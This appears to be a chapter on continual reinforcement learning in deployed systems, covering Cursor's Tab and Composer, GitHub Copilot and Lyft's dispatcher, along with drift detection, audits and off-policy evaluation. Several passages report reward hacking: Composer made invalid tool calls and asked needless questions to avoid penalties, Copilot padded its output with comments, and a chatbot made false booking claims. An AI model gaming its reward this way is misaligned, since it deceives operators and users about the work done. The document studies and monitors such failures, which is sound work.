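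Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, which makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalized ones less likely. If θ stands for the model's weights and J(θ) for its average reward, the direction of improvement is

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a|s, θ) · R(s, a) ], with s drawn from P(s) and a from π(a|s, θ).

Here, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the suggestion, and R is the reward. The formula holds only for suggestions made by the current model, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect fresh data. In 2025, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

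Jain reports that the resulting model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one and that programmers accept them at a 28 percent higher rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the previous model, the new one would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and programmers would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. The simplified reward would rise from 5 to 10.6, almost entirely because the model would make fewer suggestions that programmers reject.

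In this formula, the distribution of situations P(s) does not depend on the model's weights. In practice, an accepted suggestion becomes part of the code that the model sees next. If the distribution is really P_θ(s), the full gradient has a second term,

Σₛ ∇P_θ(s) · E[R(s, a)],

which measures how the model's reward changes because its suggestions lead to different code. Cursor's formula leaves this term out, much as the retrained effort agent ignored its own effect on demand. The model gets no credit for a suggestion that makes later work easier and no penalty for one that causes trouble ten minutes later. The omission also has an advantage, because the formula does not directly reward the model for steering programmers towards code that is easy to predict. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that such an incentive could still return if a company repeatedly selects the most successful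 versions.

### Why acceptance rate misled GitHub

GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company's developers optimized the original Copilot to maximize its acceptance rate, but later realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Cursor's simplified reward has a similar bias. A closing bracket with a 95 percent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.70, while a twenty-line function with a 30 percent chance has one of 0.05, although the function would save far more typing. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size.

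The old measure had rewarded the model for being brief. GitHub began to optimize for several others too, including the number of accepted characters that stay in the code. It reports 20 percent more of these characters and a 12 percent higher acceptance rate with its newer model. But the reinforcement learning used to train an early version rewarded padding, and that version wrote overly long completions filled with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

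These gains came from something close to train-then-fix. GitHub tests a new model on recorded tasks, then with its own developers, then against the existing model with live users, and releases it only if the improvement holds up. GitHub's 12 percent and Cursor's 28 percent do not show which approach is better, because the two companies started from different models.

### Cursor Composer and its two exploits

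Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how Cursor trains it on live use. They argue that real users provide better training data than simulated ones, because engineers can simulate a programmer's computer much more accurately than they can simulate the programmer.

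In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small units of text that a language model processes) from users' sessions and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The whole process takes about five hours. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, Cursor measured these changes:

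| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28 percent |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13 percent |
| Waiting time | −10.3 percent |

Jackson and colleagues also report two ways in which Composer learned to exploit its reward. One involved tool calls, the commands by which the model reads a file or runs a program. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20 percent of the time. A valid attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes valid attempts less likely, and invalid calls, which carry no penalty, become more common. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, until Cursor began to count them as negative examples.

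The other exploit was to ask needless questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so asking the user to clarify a request carried no risk of a penalty. With the same invented numbers, a question that earns 0 is better than an edit that earns −0.6. Cursor could not penalize all questions, because some requests are ambiguous. Its engineers saw the share of edits falling and changed the reward to stop the decline.

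According to Jackson and colleagues, live training makes such exploits more likely but also harder to hide, because real users want their work done and will complain. Each exploit then serves as a bug report. This works when an exploit annoys users or changes a number that somebody is watching, as both of these exploits eventually did. It works less well for an edit that looks right and fails a month later, because the programmer might keep the edit without complaining, and it would count as a success.

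Training before release produces exploits too. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model that the company trained on simulated coding sessions. During training, the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used only the command line instead of its other tools. Cursor added rewards to correct such behaviour. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that the next version trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks, and that Cursor warned this had made it more prone to exploiting its reward. Freezing a model therefore does not prevent exploits, but it gives engineers time to look for them before release.

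Cursor did not rely on live learning alone to improve these later models. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on the company's own benchmark, which it builds from its engineers' coding sessions, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5. The benchmark and the live comparison measure different things, so the size of this gain does not show that offline training contributes more than live learning.

Longer tasks will make live learning harder. Users currently respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before anyone checks the result. In its account of Composer 2.5, Cursor notes that a single failed tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward, so even a trustworthy reward may do little to identify which action to change. Cursor therefore inserts a written hint where the mistake occurred, sees how the hint changes the model's choices, and trains the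 model to make those choices without it.

### What Lyft allowed its system to learn

Lyft's engineers began work on their online matching system in early 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting demand and the supply of drivers. According to Azagirre and colleagues, earlier reinforcement learning systems for ride matching learned from a large set of past trips and then kept the same value estimates for an extended period, such as a week. Lyft's system updates its estimates continuously from trips and from waiting. It treats a few seconds of waiting as a very short trip with no fare, so the estimated value of a place falls when drivers wait there.

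Each estimate is a weighted sum of factors such as map squares, times of day and vehicle types, so a trip in one street also affects the estimates for nearby streets. The engineers decided against deep neural networks because they considered them too opaque for such an important system. The rule for updating the values and the procedure for pairing drivers with riders also stay fixed. Lyft's system can therefore learn to overvalue a district, but it is far less capable than a coding agent of acquiring an unexpected kind of behaviour.

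It still took until late 2021 to launch. An early version ignored some complications of the market and recommended many poor matches. In the final month-long trial, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 percent. The company estimated from the trial that the system would bring in over $30 million in extra revenue a year and let drivers serve millions more riders.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes a dispatcher at the ride-hailing company DiDi that, like Lyft's, learns its values live, with no prior training on past data. In DiDi's tests, it raised drivers' total income and the share of completed trips in larger cities, and the company then deployed it fully in one major international city.

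### Continual learning or frequent retraining?

Lyft compared its new system with an older matching method that did not account for where a trip would leave the driver. The 13 percent improvement therefore combines the benefits of planning ahead and learning continuously. Much of it may come from planning ahead. Azagirre and colleagues found that driver values follow a daily and a weekly cycle, and a frozen table with a value for each hour of the week could store both. Continuous learning adds the most when one week differs from the last, as it did at New Year in Miami.

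Cursor's figures also don't show whether frequent updates caused the improvements. Tab's new model differed from the old one in its training method and reward as well as in how often Cursor updated it. Composer may have improved because it learned from real users, and Cursor could in principle have collected the same sessions for a month and trained on them once. Jackson and colleagues say that training on data from older versions is harder, which is a good reason to update often. But as Behdin and colleagues point out for Tab, the training method requires fresh data and would do so even if programmers' habits never changed. A five-hour update cycle is therefore not evidence that programming changes within hours.

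Composer also falls between the two approaches. Cursor tests each version before releasing it and keeps it fixed until the next release, and engineers revise the reward when they find an exploit. A defender of train-then-fix could describe this as very frequent retraining.

All these figures come from companies reporting on their own products, and none of the trials at Lyft or Cursor isolates the effect of updating more often. Cursor could isolate it by training two copies of one model with the same reward, updating one every five hours and the other every week, and comparing them on outcomes that the reward does not include. Lyft could alternate between its live driver values and the values it recorded for the same hour a week earlier.

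## Detecting drift and finding its cause

Engineers need to know when an agent's environment has changed and whether the agent caused the change, whether they retrain it every month or every five hours. Statistical tests on the agent's ordinary records can detect a change. Finding the cause usually requires a comparison that the operator sets up in advance, such as with a group of users the agent does not serve.

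### What an operator can watch

Inputs are available before the agent acts, but they can change harmlessly. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) gives the example of new data that lie far from a model's decision boundary, on the correct side. If a lender approves everyone with a credit score above 600, an influx of applicants with scores of 800 changes the inputs without making the decisions worse. Inputs can also stay the same while their consequences change, as when drivers start to decline long trips that riders request as often as before.

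How well a detector works also depends on its inputs. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that manage computer systems, including one that sends a slow request to a second server. General-purpose detectors learn a model of the environment's transitions and signal a change when the model stops fitting. They performed poorly because real workloads vary irregularly. Detection improved when engineers picked a few relevant features, such as the job arrival rate.

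The agent's actions are also easy to record, and they can reveal an exploit, as Composer's falling share of edits did. But a learning agent's actions are supposed to change, so a shift in them may only mean that it is learning.

Reward is closer to what the operator wants, but it can fall because the world, the judges' standards or the objective has changed. Later outcomes, such as whether a piece of code still works after a month, are often the best evidence of whether the agent did its job. But they arrive last, and by then the agent may have repeated the same mistake many times.

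### The cumulative-sum test

A small drop in average reward is hard to see in any single result. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small shortfalls until they become convincing. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, describe the version that factories use. Applied to reward, it works as follows:

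1. Choose the normal mean μ₀, an allowance K and a threshold H.
2. Start a running sum C at zero.
3. After each reward x, set C ← max(0, C + (μ₀ − K) − x).
4. Signal a drop when C exceeds H.

With a normal mean of 1 and an allowance of 0.1, rewards of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3 take the sum to 0.4, then 0.1, then 0.7. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a long run of good results cannot hide a later drop. The allowance keeps ordinary noise from pushing the sum steadily upwards. Operators usually set it to half the drop they want to detect. According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), this gives the shortest delay in detecting a drop of that size among tests of this type with the same rate of false alarms.

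Siegmund's approximation gives the average number of steps before an alarm:

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with b = H + 1.166.

Here the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and Δ is the true drop minus the allowance. If nothing has changed, Δ is −K and the formula gives the average time to a false alarm. After a real drop, it gives the average delay before detection.

Suppose the operator wants to detect a drop of 0.2 and sets the allowance at 0.1. To compare thresholds, suppose also that such a drop happens once every 5,000 steps, each step of delay loses 0.2 in reward, and each false alarm loses 10 through needless retraining.

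| Threshold | Steps between false alarms | Delay in steps | Loss per 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 26 | 839 |
| 10 | 305 | 67 | 177 |
| 20 | 3,200 | 162 | 48 |
| 30 | 25,100 | 262 | 54 |

At a threshold of 5, the test detects the drop quickly but raises about 83 false alarms in 5,000 steps. Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 adds about 100 steps of delay and makes false alarms ten times rarer. Raising it from 20 to 30 adds another 100 steps, but by then false alarms are so rare that the extra delay does more harm than the avoided false alarms would. Given these losses from delay and false alarms, any threshold between 20 and 30 is reasonable.

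The delay also depends on the size of the drop. At a threshold of 20, the same test takes about 50 steps to detect a drop of 0.5 but about 1,000 to detect one of 0.05. The smaller drop is below the allowance, so the sum has no upward trend and reaches the threshold only by chance.

*Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) calls Siegmund's approximations fairly accurate for small shifts. These approximations assume independent, normally distributed results around a known mean, but rewards in a ride market fall every night. Engineers can subtract the average reward for the same hour in earlier weeks, although a storm that lowers many rewards in a row will still cause extra false alarms. It is therefore safer to set the threshold by running the test on past periods without important changes.

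### A window that sets its own length

The cumulative-sum test needs a normal mean and a drop size in advance. Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, needs neither. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users would not have to guess how fast their data change. It keeps a window of recent results and, after each new one:

1. adds the result to the window;
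2. tries every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part;
3. drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than a threshold ε.

The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks soon after a change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the threshold for results between 0 and 1 as

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ),

where n is the length of the window, m is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, and δ is a confidence setting, with smaller values giving fewer false alarms. Suppose the window holds 2,000 ratings, each 1 for a satisfied rider and 0 for a dissatisfied one, and δ is 0.05. If the two parts are equal, ε is about 0.077. A fall in satisfaction from 80 to 70 percent therefore triggers the test, while a fall to 75 percent would need about 2,600 ratings on each side. Published versions of the formula use different constants, and halving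 m would raise the first threshold to 0.11.

The threshold is high partly because the test checks many splits, and each could raise a false alarm. An operator who knows the normal mean and how large a drop matters will usually do better with a cumulative sum. ADWIN suits markets where nobody knows these numbers, and its window can also be used for tracking.

### When the policy changes as well

Either test can signal drift when the agent has only learned. Suppose action *a* always earns a reward of 1 and action *b* always earns 0. If the agent goes from choosing *a* half the time to choosing it 90 percent of the time, its average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although the environment has not changed.

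In *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri (2020) correct for this by estimating what one reference policy would have earned in both periods. They weight each result by the reference policy's probability of taking that action, divided by the agent's probability of taking it. If the reference policy chooses both actions equally often, the later results for *a* get a weight of 0.5/0.9 and those for *b* get 0.5/0.1. The weighted average is 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) × 1 + 0.1 × (0.5/0.1) × 0 = 0.5, the same as before. A difference that remains after weighting is evidence that the environment has changed.

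Their detector compares batches of 100 episodes collected ten updates apart and feeds the results into a cumulative sum. In simulations of a pendulum and of a car climbing out of a valley, with 50 runs per setting, it detected every change, within an average of about four to five updates. It raised no false alarms, though one could occur only in the 50 updates before the change in each run.

The correction works only while the policies being compared are similar. If the agent now almost never takes an action that the reference policy favours, a few results get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. To avoid this, Canonaco and colleagues used a tiny learning rate while the detector was running, so the agent barely learned until the alarm. The method also detects only changes that affect reward, and the researchers left identifying the type of change to future work.

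### Comparing with a held-out group

Withholding the learner from a random group of users can show how it influences users' preferences and separate the drift it causes from external drift. The held-out users get a fixed policy or no agent, so they experience the same outside events without the learner. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same idea in medicine, where a held-out group receives standard care whatever the model predicts. It notes that such groups are hard to set up for some clinical models, including those that predict death or hospital readmission.

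In an invented example, 80 percent of users in both groups are satisfied at the start. Six months later, satisfaction has fallen by 8 points among users served by the learner and by 3 points among those held out. The 3-point drop is an estimate of the effect of outside events, and the remaining 5 points are attributable to the learner.

That estimate may be very uncertain. If the operator surveys 1,000 different people in each group on each date, the 95 percent margin of error is about 5.2 points, so the learner may have had no effect. With 10,000 people in each survey, the margin is about 1.6 points. A small held-out group limits the number of people who miss any benefits of the learner but makes moderate harm hard to detect.

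Two problems could also be contributing to the 5-point gap. The learner's past actions may have changed its users (agent-caused drift), or a recent update may have made the service worse. To tell these apart, the operator can give a random sample from each group the same fixed policy for a few weeks. If the gap persists, past exposure to the learner has probably changed the users. If it disappears, the current policy probably caused it, unless the change in users wore off during the test.

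A fixed policy also affects people, and it may serve them worse as it goes out of date. This could cause some of the 3-point fall, so outside events may account for less of it. Giving the held-out group no agent avoids the problem, but people cannot rate a service they do not receive, so the operator has to compare something else, such as how often people in each group travel.

The comparison fails if the groups affect each other. Suppose outside events lowered satisfaction by only 1 point, and the held-out riders lost another 2 because the learner kept sending the nearest drivers to its own riders. The learner's riders would still have lost 8 points and the held-out riders 3, so the comparison would still put the learner's effect at 5 points, although the learner had caused 7 of the 8 points its own riders lost.

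Interference can also make a useless policy look good. If the learner's riders gain 2 points only because an equally large held-out group loses 2, the comparison shows a benefit of 4. Extending the learner to everyone would bring no benefit, because there would be no other group to take drivers from. Assigning whole cities instead of individual riders prevents most of this competition, but leaves few units to compare. Switchback experiments, which alternate policies over time, are another option when the effects are short-lived.

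### Changing predictions on purpose

An operator who has no held-out group can vary the agent's outputs and check whether later data change with them. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. "Performative drift" is the paper's term for drift caused by the agent.

The method assumes that predictions make similar cases more or less common, and that this happens fast enough to show within a trial period. It has three stages:

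1. Divide the cases into bands by one feature, such as income, and predict the same result for everyone in a band. After a fixed number of cases, swap the predictions between the bands.
2. For each trial period, compare the first and last cases to see how the shares of correctly and incorrectly predicted cases have changed.
3. Use a statistical test to check whether the changes differ between the correct and incorrect predictions.

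Suppose a lender approves everyone in the low-income band and rejects everyone in the high-income band, then reverses the policy. If approvals attract similar applicants, low-income applications will grow in the first period and high-income applications in the second. If low-income applications were growing for outside reasons, they would keep growing after the reversal.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. It usually detected strong effects but missed many weak ones, and longer trial periods improved detection. In a variant where predictions made similar cases rarer, it detected the weakest effect in 4 percent of runs, an effect ten times stronger in 50 percent, and one a hundred times stronger in 100 percent. When predictions had no effect, the method signalled performative drift in up to 20 percent of runs, although its significance level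 was 1 percent. Operators should therefore measure the false-alarm rate themselves before relying on the method.

Sudden external changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. Gradual change caused few problems in the tests, but the researchers say that if a cluster of applicants moves from one band to another before the trial period ends, the method will wrongly count the move as an effect of the predictions.

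The comparison with ordinary detectors shows that monitoring only a model's errors can miss performative drift. DDM, which signals only when errors increase, never detected it, because in these simulations the drift made the model more accurate. ADWIN, which monitored the data instead, detected all but the weakest effects when paired with a simple classifier, and was more reliable than the new method. But ADWIN doesn't distinguish performative drift from external drift, since it gives the same signal for both.

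The checkerboard method also worked less well alongside a live model. Detection fell noticeably even when a simple classifier handled a quarter of the cases, because the classifier quickly drove the data to a stable state. An operator who starts testing after a policy has become performatively stable may therefore find no drift, even though the policy has reshaped the market.

The method has other limits. It requires deliberately wrong predictions, which a lender might accept but a hospital probably could not. It failed on a credit-card dataset in which only 0.17 percent of cases were positive. Because no dataset with known performative drift existed, the researchers added artificial effects to all three real datasets.

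In 2026, Gower-Winter and Krempl, in *Actions Have Consequences*, proposed a simpler test for use before deployment. It assigns one of two predictions at random to each case and compares the outcomes. If the outcome is positive with probability α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, the number of cases needed in each group is about

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

This gives 190 cases per group for outcomes of 50 and 60 percent, and about 19,200 for 50 and 51 percent. At these sizes, an average result only just reaches significance, so a test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many cases.

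Gower-Winter and Krempl applied the test to records from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion website that had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant but tiny effect in the men's data and no detectable effect in the women's. The test detected the effect in only 52 percent of random samples of 100,000 records from the men's data.

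This test is narrower than the checkerboard method. It shows whether a prediction changes the outcome of the same case, which any useful recommendation should do, but not whether today's recommendations change what users want next month. It can also miss effects that cancel out, such as when a prediction helps half the people and harms the other half. The researchers have not yet extended it to delayed or unreliable outcomes.

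### When reward rises and outcomes worsen

Monitoring is hardest when the agent has influenced the people or records that produce its reward. A test for falling reward won't raise an alarm, because reward is rising. A test for any change will, but the operator may mistake the alarm for good news. A held-out comparison based on the same reward is also misleading, because it correctly shows that the agent raised ratings but doesn't show whether users are better off.

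One check is to have people from both groups rate the same saved conversations, without telling them which policy produced each one. Suppose a chatbot's operator gets these invented approval rates:

| Who judges | Learner's replies | Fixed policy's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Users served by the learner | 82 percent | 76 percent |
| Held-out users | 70 percent | 75 percent |

The learner's own users prefer its replies by 6 points, while held-out users prefer the fixed policy's by 5. If the operator assigned people to the groups at random and few have left, exposure to the learner probably caused the difference. The ratings do not show whether the change in preferences was harmful, because users may have learned to appreciate better advice. The check also cannot detect flattery that works equally well on everyone, since both groups would approve of it.

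The operator therefore also needs to measure an outcome that does not depend on approval. For a booking assistant, this could be whether the airline has a record of the ticket. This check would have exposed the false claims of Williams and colleagues' chatbot, but not its later tactic of talking users out of booking. To detect that tactic, the operator would also need to count abandoned bookings and compare the number with that in the held-out group. People who stop using the service should stay in these counts, because otherwise an agent that drives away dissatisfied users will appear to improve.

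### How long a measure stays independent

A measure kept out of the reward is useful because training does not push the agent to raise it at the expense of what it is meant to track. It loses that protection when engineers add it to the reward. For example, once GitHub began to optimize Copilot for the number of accepted characters that stay in the code, that number was no longer an independent check on Copilot.

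Repeatedly keeping the version with the best audit score can have the same effect more slowly, much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Chance also inflates the winning score. If ten versions are equally good and the audit score has random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. Retesting the winner on fresh cases removes this inflation, but not the advantage a version gains by exploiting the measure. How long a measure stays useful therefore depends mainly on how many choices engineers base on it. They can notice more easily when it is becoming less useful if they keep a second measure and use it only to check the first.

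Delayed outcomes can be harder for an agent to exploit, especially if its training rewards only immediate results, but they also delay the detection of faults. Suppose an outcome takes 30 days to appear, and a fault lowers its daily average by one standard deviation. A cumulative-sum test with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 would take about 10 more days to detect the drop, or about 40 days from the start of the fault. An agent updated every five hours would go through about 192 versions in that time, so engineers would need to record which version handled each case to trace the fault.

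Using only the outcomes that have already arrived shortens the wait but can distort the result. If failures appear within days while successes take a month to confirm, the latest cases will always look worse than older ones. Comparing cases by their results at the same age, such as seven days, avoids this. Early results are still only a substitute for the final outcome, and the agent may make them less predictive of it, for instance by writing code that works for a week but fails in the second month.

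Audits, in which experts examine a random sample of cases, can uncover harm that no automatic measure records. Finding rare harm requires large samples. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable and the agent gives harmful advice in a quarter of their conversations, the overall rate is 0.5 percent. An audit of 100 conversations then has a 61 percent chance of finding nothing, and a 95 percent chance of finding at least one harmful case requires about 600. Sampling more heavily from users who seem vulnerable reduces the number needed, provided the auditors can identify them.

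An audit also loses independence if the agent can recognize audited cases, or if the auditors rely on explanations that the agent wrote. Even when an audit is well run, each time engineers correct the reward for a fault the auditors reported, the remaining faults are increasingly ones those auditors miss. New auditors with different expertise can help counter this, as can rechecking old cases once their long-term results are known.

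## Testing and approving updates

When a policy stops working well, engineers need a replacement, but the replacement may be worse, so they usually update in stages. After a trigger starts the retraining, they test the new policy on recorded or simulated cases, release it to a few users, and then release it to everyone. They keep the old policy ready in case they need to switch back.

### What starts an update

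The simplest trigger for an update is a schedule, such as retraining every week. A schedule needs no monitoring, but it reacts late to sudden changes and retrains even when nothing has changed. An alarm from a drift detector reacts faster to sudden changes but can miss slow ones. A continual learner needs no separate trigger because each batch of experience produces an update, but testing has to keep pace with those updates. Many operators would benefit from combining a regular schedule with an alarm for sudden changes.

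Retraining immediately after an alarm can achieve little. If the training data cover the last 30 days and conditions changed yesterday, only a thirtieth of the data describes the new conditions, so the retrained policy will closely resemble the old one. Engineers can give the latest data more weight, or use a simple baseline policy until they have collected enough new data. If the agent caused the drift, each release can also set off the next alarm, as happened with the effort agent whose swings grew with every retraining.

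### From recorded cases to full release

Tests on recorded cases catch many faults before they reach users. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor tests Composer for significant regressions from the previous version. Comparing each version only with the one before it would let small losses accumulate. If every update made the agent 0.1 percent worse, too little for the tests to detect, a year of updates every five hours would leave it with about 17 percent of its original performance. An occasional comparison with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

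The next stage is a limited release, which tries the new policy on a small share of real users to limit the harm it can do. Suppose a new version raises the share of sessions with a serious error from 1 to 2 percent. Engineers need about 2,300 sessions with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. A service with 100,000 sessions a day would collect them in just over two days by giving the new version to 1 percent of its users, but to collect them in five hours it would have to give it to about 11 percent. An operator that updates every few hours must therefore put more people at risk in each trial, accept weaker evidence or let several versions share one trial.

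A limited release is also weak evidence of how a whole market will respond. If a new dispatch policy serves only 1 percent of riders, those riders may gain only at other riders' expense, as with held-out groups, and the release is too small to change where drivers choose to work.

### What a rollback cannot restore

A rollback replaces the new policy with the previous one. This fixes a fault in the policy itself, such as bad weights, but it doesn't undo any changes the new policy has made to the environment. If there are such changes, the old policy will run in a different environment than it did before.

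The robot that can walk or run shows how misleading this can be. Suppose engineers switch it from walking to running for 30 days, then switch it back. Running earns 7.47 on its last day, and walking earns 5.92 the next day. An operator who compared these two days would conclude that the rollback was a mistake, but walking would have earned 8 if the robot had never run. Switching back does not repair the damage that running did to the motors, but it is the right decision if the robot still has many days to work.

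Markets and people may take longer to recover from a policy's effects than engineers take to change the policy, and they may not recover at all. The old policy's test results may no longer apply, so engineers should check it against recent data before a rollback. If the drift has been large, a third policy may be better than both the old and the current one.

If engineers restore a continual learner's old weights but leave its reward unchanged, it may learn the same fault again. For example, restoring an earlier version of Composer would not have stopped it from learning to make invalid tool calls while those calls still carried no penalty. Engineers have to correct the reward before they let the learner resume learning.

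### Estimating a new policy's reward from old records

Some damage is irreversible, so it is useful to estimate a policy's reward before deploying it. Off-policy evaluation does this with data that another policy collected. Its basic tool is importance weighting. A drift detector described earlier used the same tool to separate changes in the environment from changes in the policy.

Suppose a support system can answer a question itself (action *a*) or pass it to a person (action *b*). The old policy chose *a* in 80 percent of cases and *b* in 20 percent, at random. The new policy would choose *a* in 30 percent and *b* in 70 percent. The logs contain 1,000 cases:

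| Action | Cases | Average reward | Weight (new probability / old) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 800 | 5 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 1,500 |
| *b* | 200 | 7 | 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 | 4,900 |

The weighted totals add up to 6,400, so the estimate for the new policy is 6.4 per case, compared with 5.4 for the old one. The method works only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one would take. If the old policy had always answered the question itself, the logs would contain no evidence about passing it on.

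The estimate becomes much noisier when a policy makes several decisions in a row, because the weights multiply. Over ten decisions, the new policy would choose *b* every time in 2.8 percent of runs. The old policy would do so in about one run in ten million, and the record of that run would get a weight of about 276,000. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of records by their average squared weight to estimate how many direct trials of the new policy the records are equivalent to. By this rule, 1,000 one-decision records are equivalent to about 390 trials, while a million ten-decision records are equivalent to only about 80.

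### The two questions behind OPEN

Importance weighting estimates how the new policy would have done in the past. If the environment drifts, engineers also need to forecast how it will do next, and if the agent causes the drift, the past trend reflects the policy that was running. OPEN, the estimator by Chandak and colleagues, therefore asks two counterfactual questions:

1. How would the new policy have performed in each past period, given the environment as it was then?
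2. How would its performance have changed from one period to the next if it had been the policy running?

Suppose the robot has chosen at random between walking and running each day for 200 days, and has run on 40 of them. Each day of running lowers later returns by 1 percent. Engineers want to know what returns the robot would get if it ran every day for the next 50 days.

To answer the first question, OPEN gives each day of running a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each day of walking a weight of 0. This gives a noisy estimate of what running would have earned on each past day. The underlying value falls from 10 to 6.69, about 0.2 percent a day. Extending that trend gives a forecast of 319 for the next 50 days. But the decline was slow only because the robot usually walked.

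For the second question, OPEN applies the weights again, based on the day before each change. A change that follows a day of running gets a weight of 5, and one that follows a day of walking gets 0. The weighted average is a fall of 1 percent a day, which lowers the forecast to 264. The uncorrected forecast was about a fifth too high.

In symbols, let Jᵢ(π) be the expected return of the new policy π in period i, and let ρᵢ be the importance weight for everything the agent did in that period. Chandak and colleagues prove that

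E_π[ Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Jᵢ(π) ] = E[ ρᵢ Ĵᵢ₊₁(π) ],

where Ĵᵢ₊₁(π) is the importance-weighted estimate for the next period, and the right-hand side is an average over data from the old policies, starting from the same environment. OPEN fits a rule that predicts each period's performance from earlier ones, then applies it repeatedly to forecast the future.

Noise in the past estimates would distort this rule. If noise made up half of the sum of their squares, an ordinary straight-line fit would give a coefficient about half the true size, and the forecast would shrink towards zero. OPEN avoids this by using instrumental-variable regression, which first predicts each period's performance from the previous period's estimate and then uses that prediction in the fit. This works because the earlier estimate is related to the next period's true performance but not to the error in the next period's estimate.

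### The assumption and the experiments

OPEN assumes that change follows a fixed pattern. The probabilities of a policy's next performance must depend only on its current performance and the policy that is running, in a way that never changes. One past value may not be enough to predict the next, because if performance rises and falls in a regular wave, the same value occurs on the way up and on the way down. Two successive values show whether performance is rising or falling. The method can therefore use many past periods, and the experiments used 400.

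The researchers tested OPEN in four simulated settings:

- the walking and running robot;
- a car whose engine weakens the faster it drives;
- a diabetes patient whose body alternates between two known conditions, whatever the treatment;
- four air ambulances serving 34 zones, where emergencies vary with outside events and frequent use slows the ambulances down.

In each task, OPEN used records from 2,000 episodes to predict a different policy's performance over the next 200. The researchers ran 30 trials for each speed of drift. OPEN's predictions were often closer to the true result than those of the other methods. A method that ignored drift did well when nothing changed but became more biased as drift got faster. A method built for external drift did better but could not account for changes the agent caused. OPEN outperformed it even on the diabetes task, where all drift was external.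 The researchers attribute this to the other method's sensitivity to its settings.

In every test setting except the robot's, the data came from a policy that followed the new one half the time and acted at random otherwise. This favoured OPEN because the records covered the new policy's actions well, but few companies would run a live service that way. Even with this advantage, OPEN's errors were sometimes large when drift was fast. It also gives a single forecast without a margin of error, and Chandak and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to use it unmodified where safety is at stake. For now, it is better suited to rejecting policies that seem likely to cause damage than to approving new ones.

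### Switching a whole market between policies

A live test avoids some of these assumptions. Riders compete for the same drivers, so a dispatch policy applied to some riders also affects the others. Engineers can therefore use a switchback experiment, as Lyft did, in which the whole market alternates between two policies in blocks of time. One policy's effects can still carry over into the next block.

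Suppose a new policy raises completed trips by 9 an hour, but after each switch the market behaves for two more hours as it did under the previous policy. Engineers choose the policy for each block at random, because strict alternation could give one policy the same hours every day. Suppose also that weather and events move each block's average up or down with a standard deviation of 12. A 30-day trial then gives these results:

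| Block length | Blocks | Average estimate | Margin of error (95 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 180 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 hours | 120 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 12 hours | 60 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 24 hours | 30 | 8.25 | 8.6 |

Short blocks underestimate the benefit because each policy gets credit for some of the other's results. Long blocks reduce this error but leave fewer comparisons. Discarding the first two hours of every block (a burn-in period) brings the average estimate to 9 for every block length. The margins stay about the same if the noise affects whole blocks, so short blocks with a burn-in period work best here.

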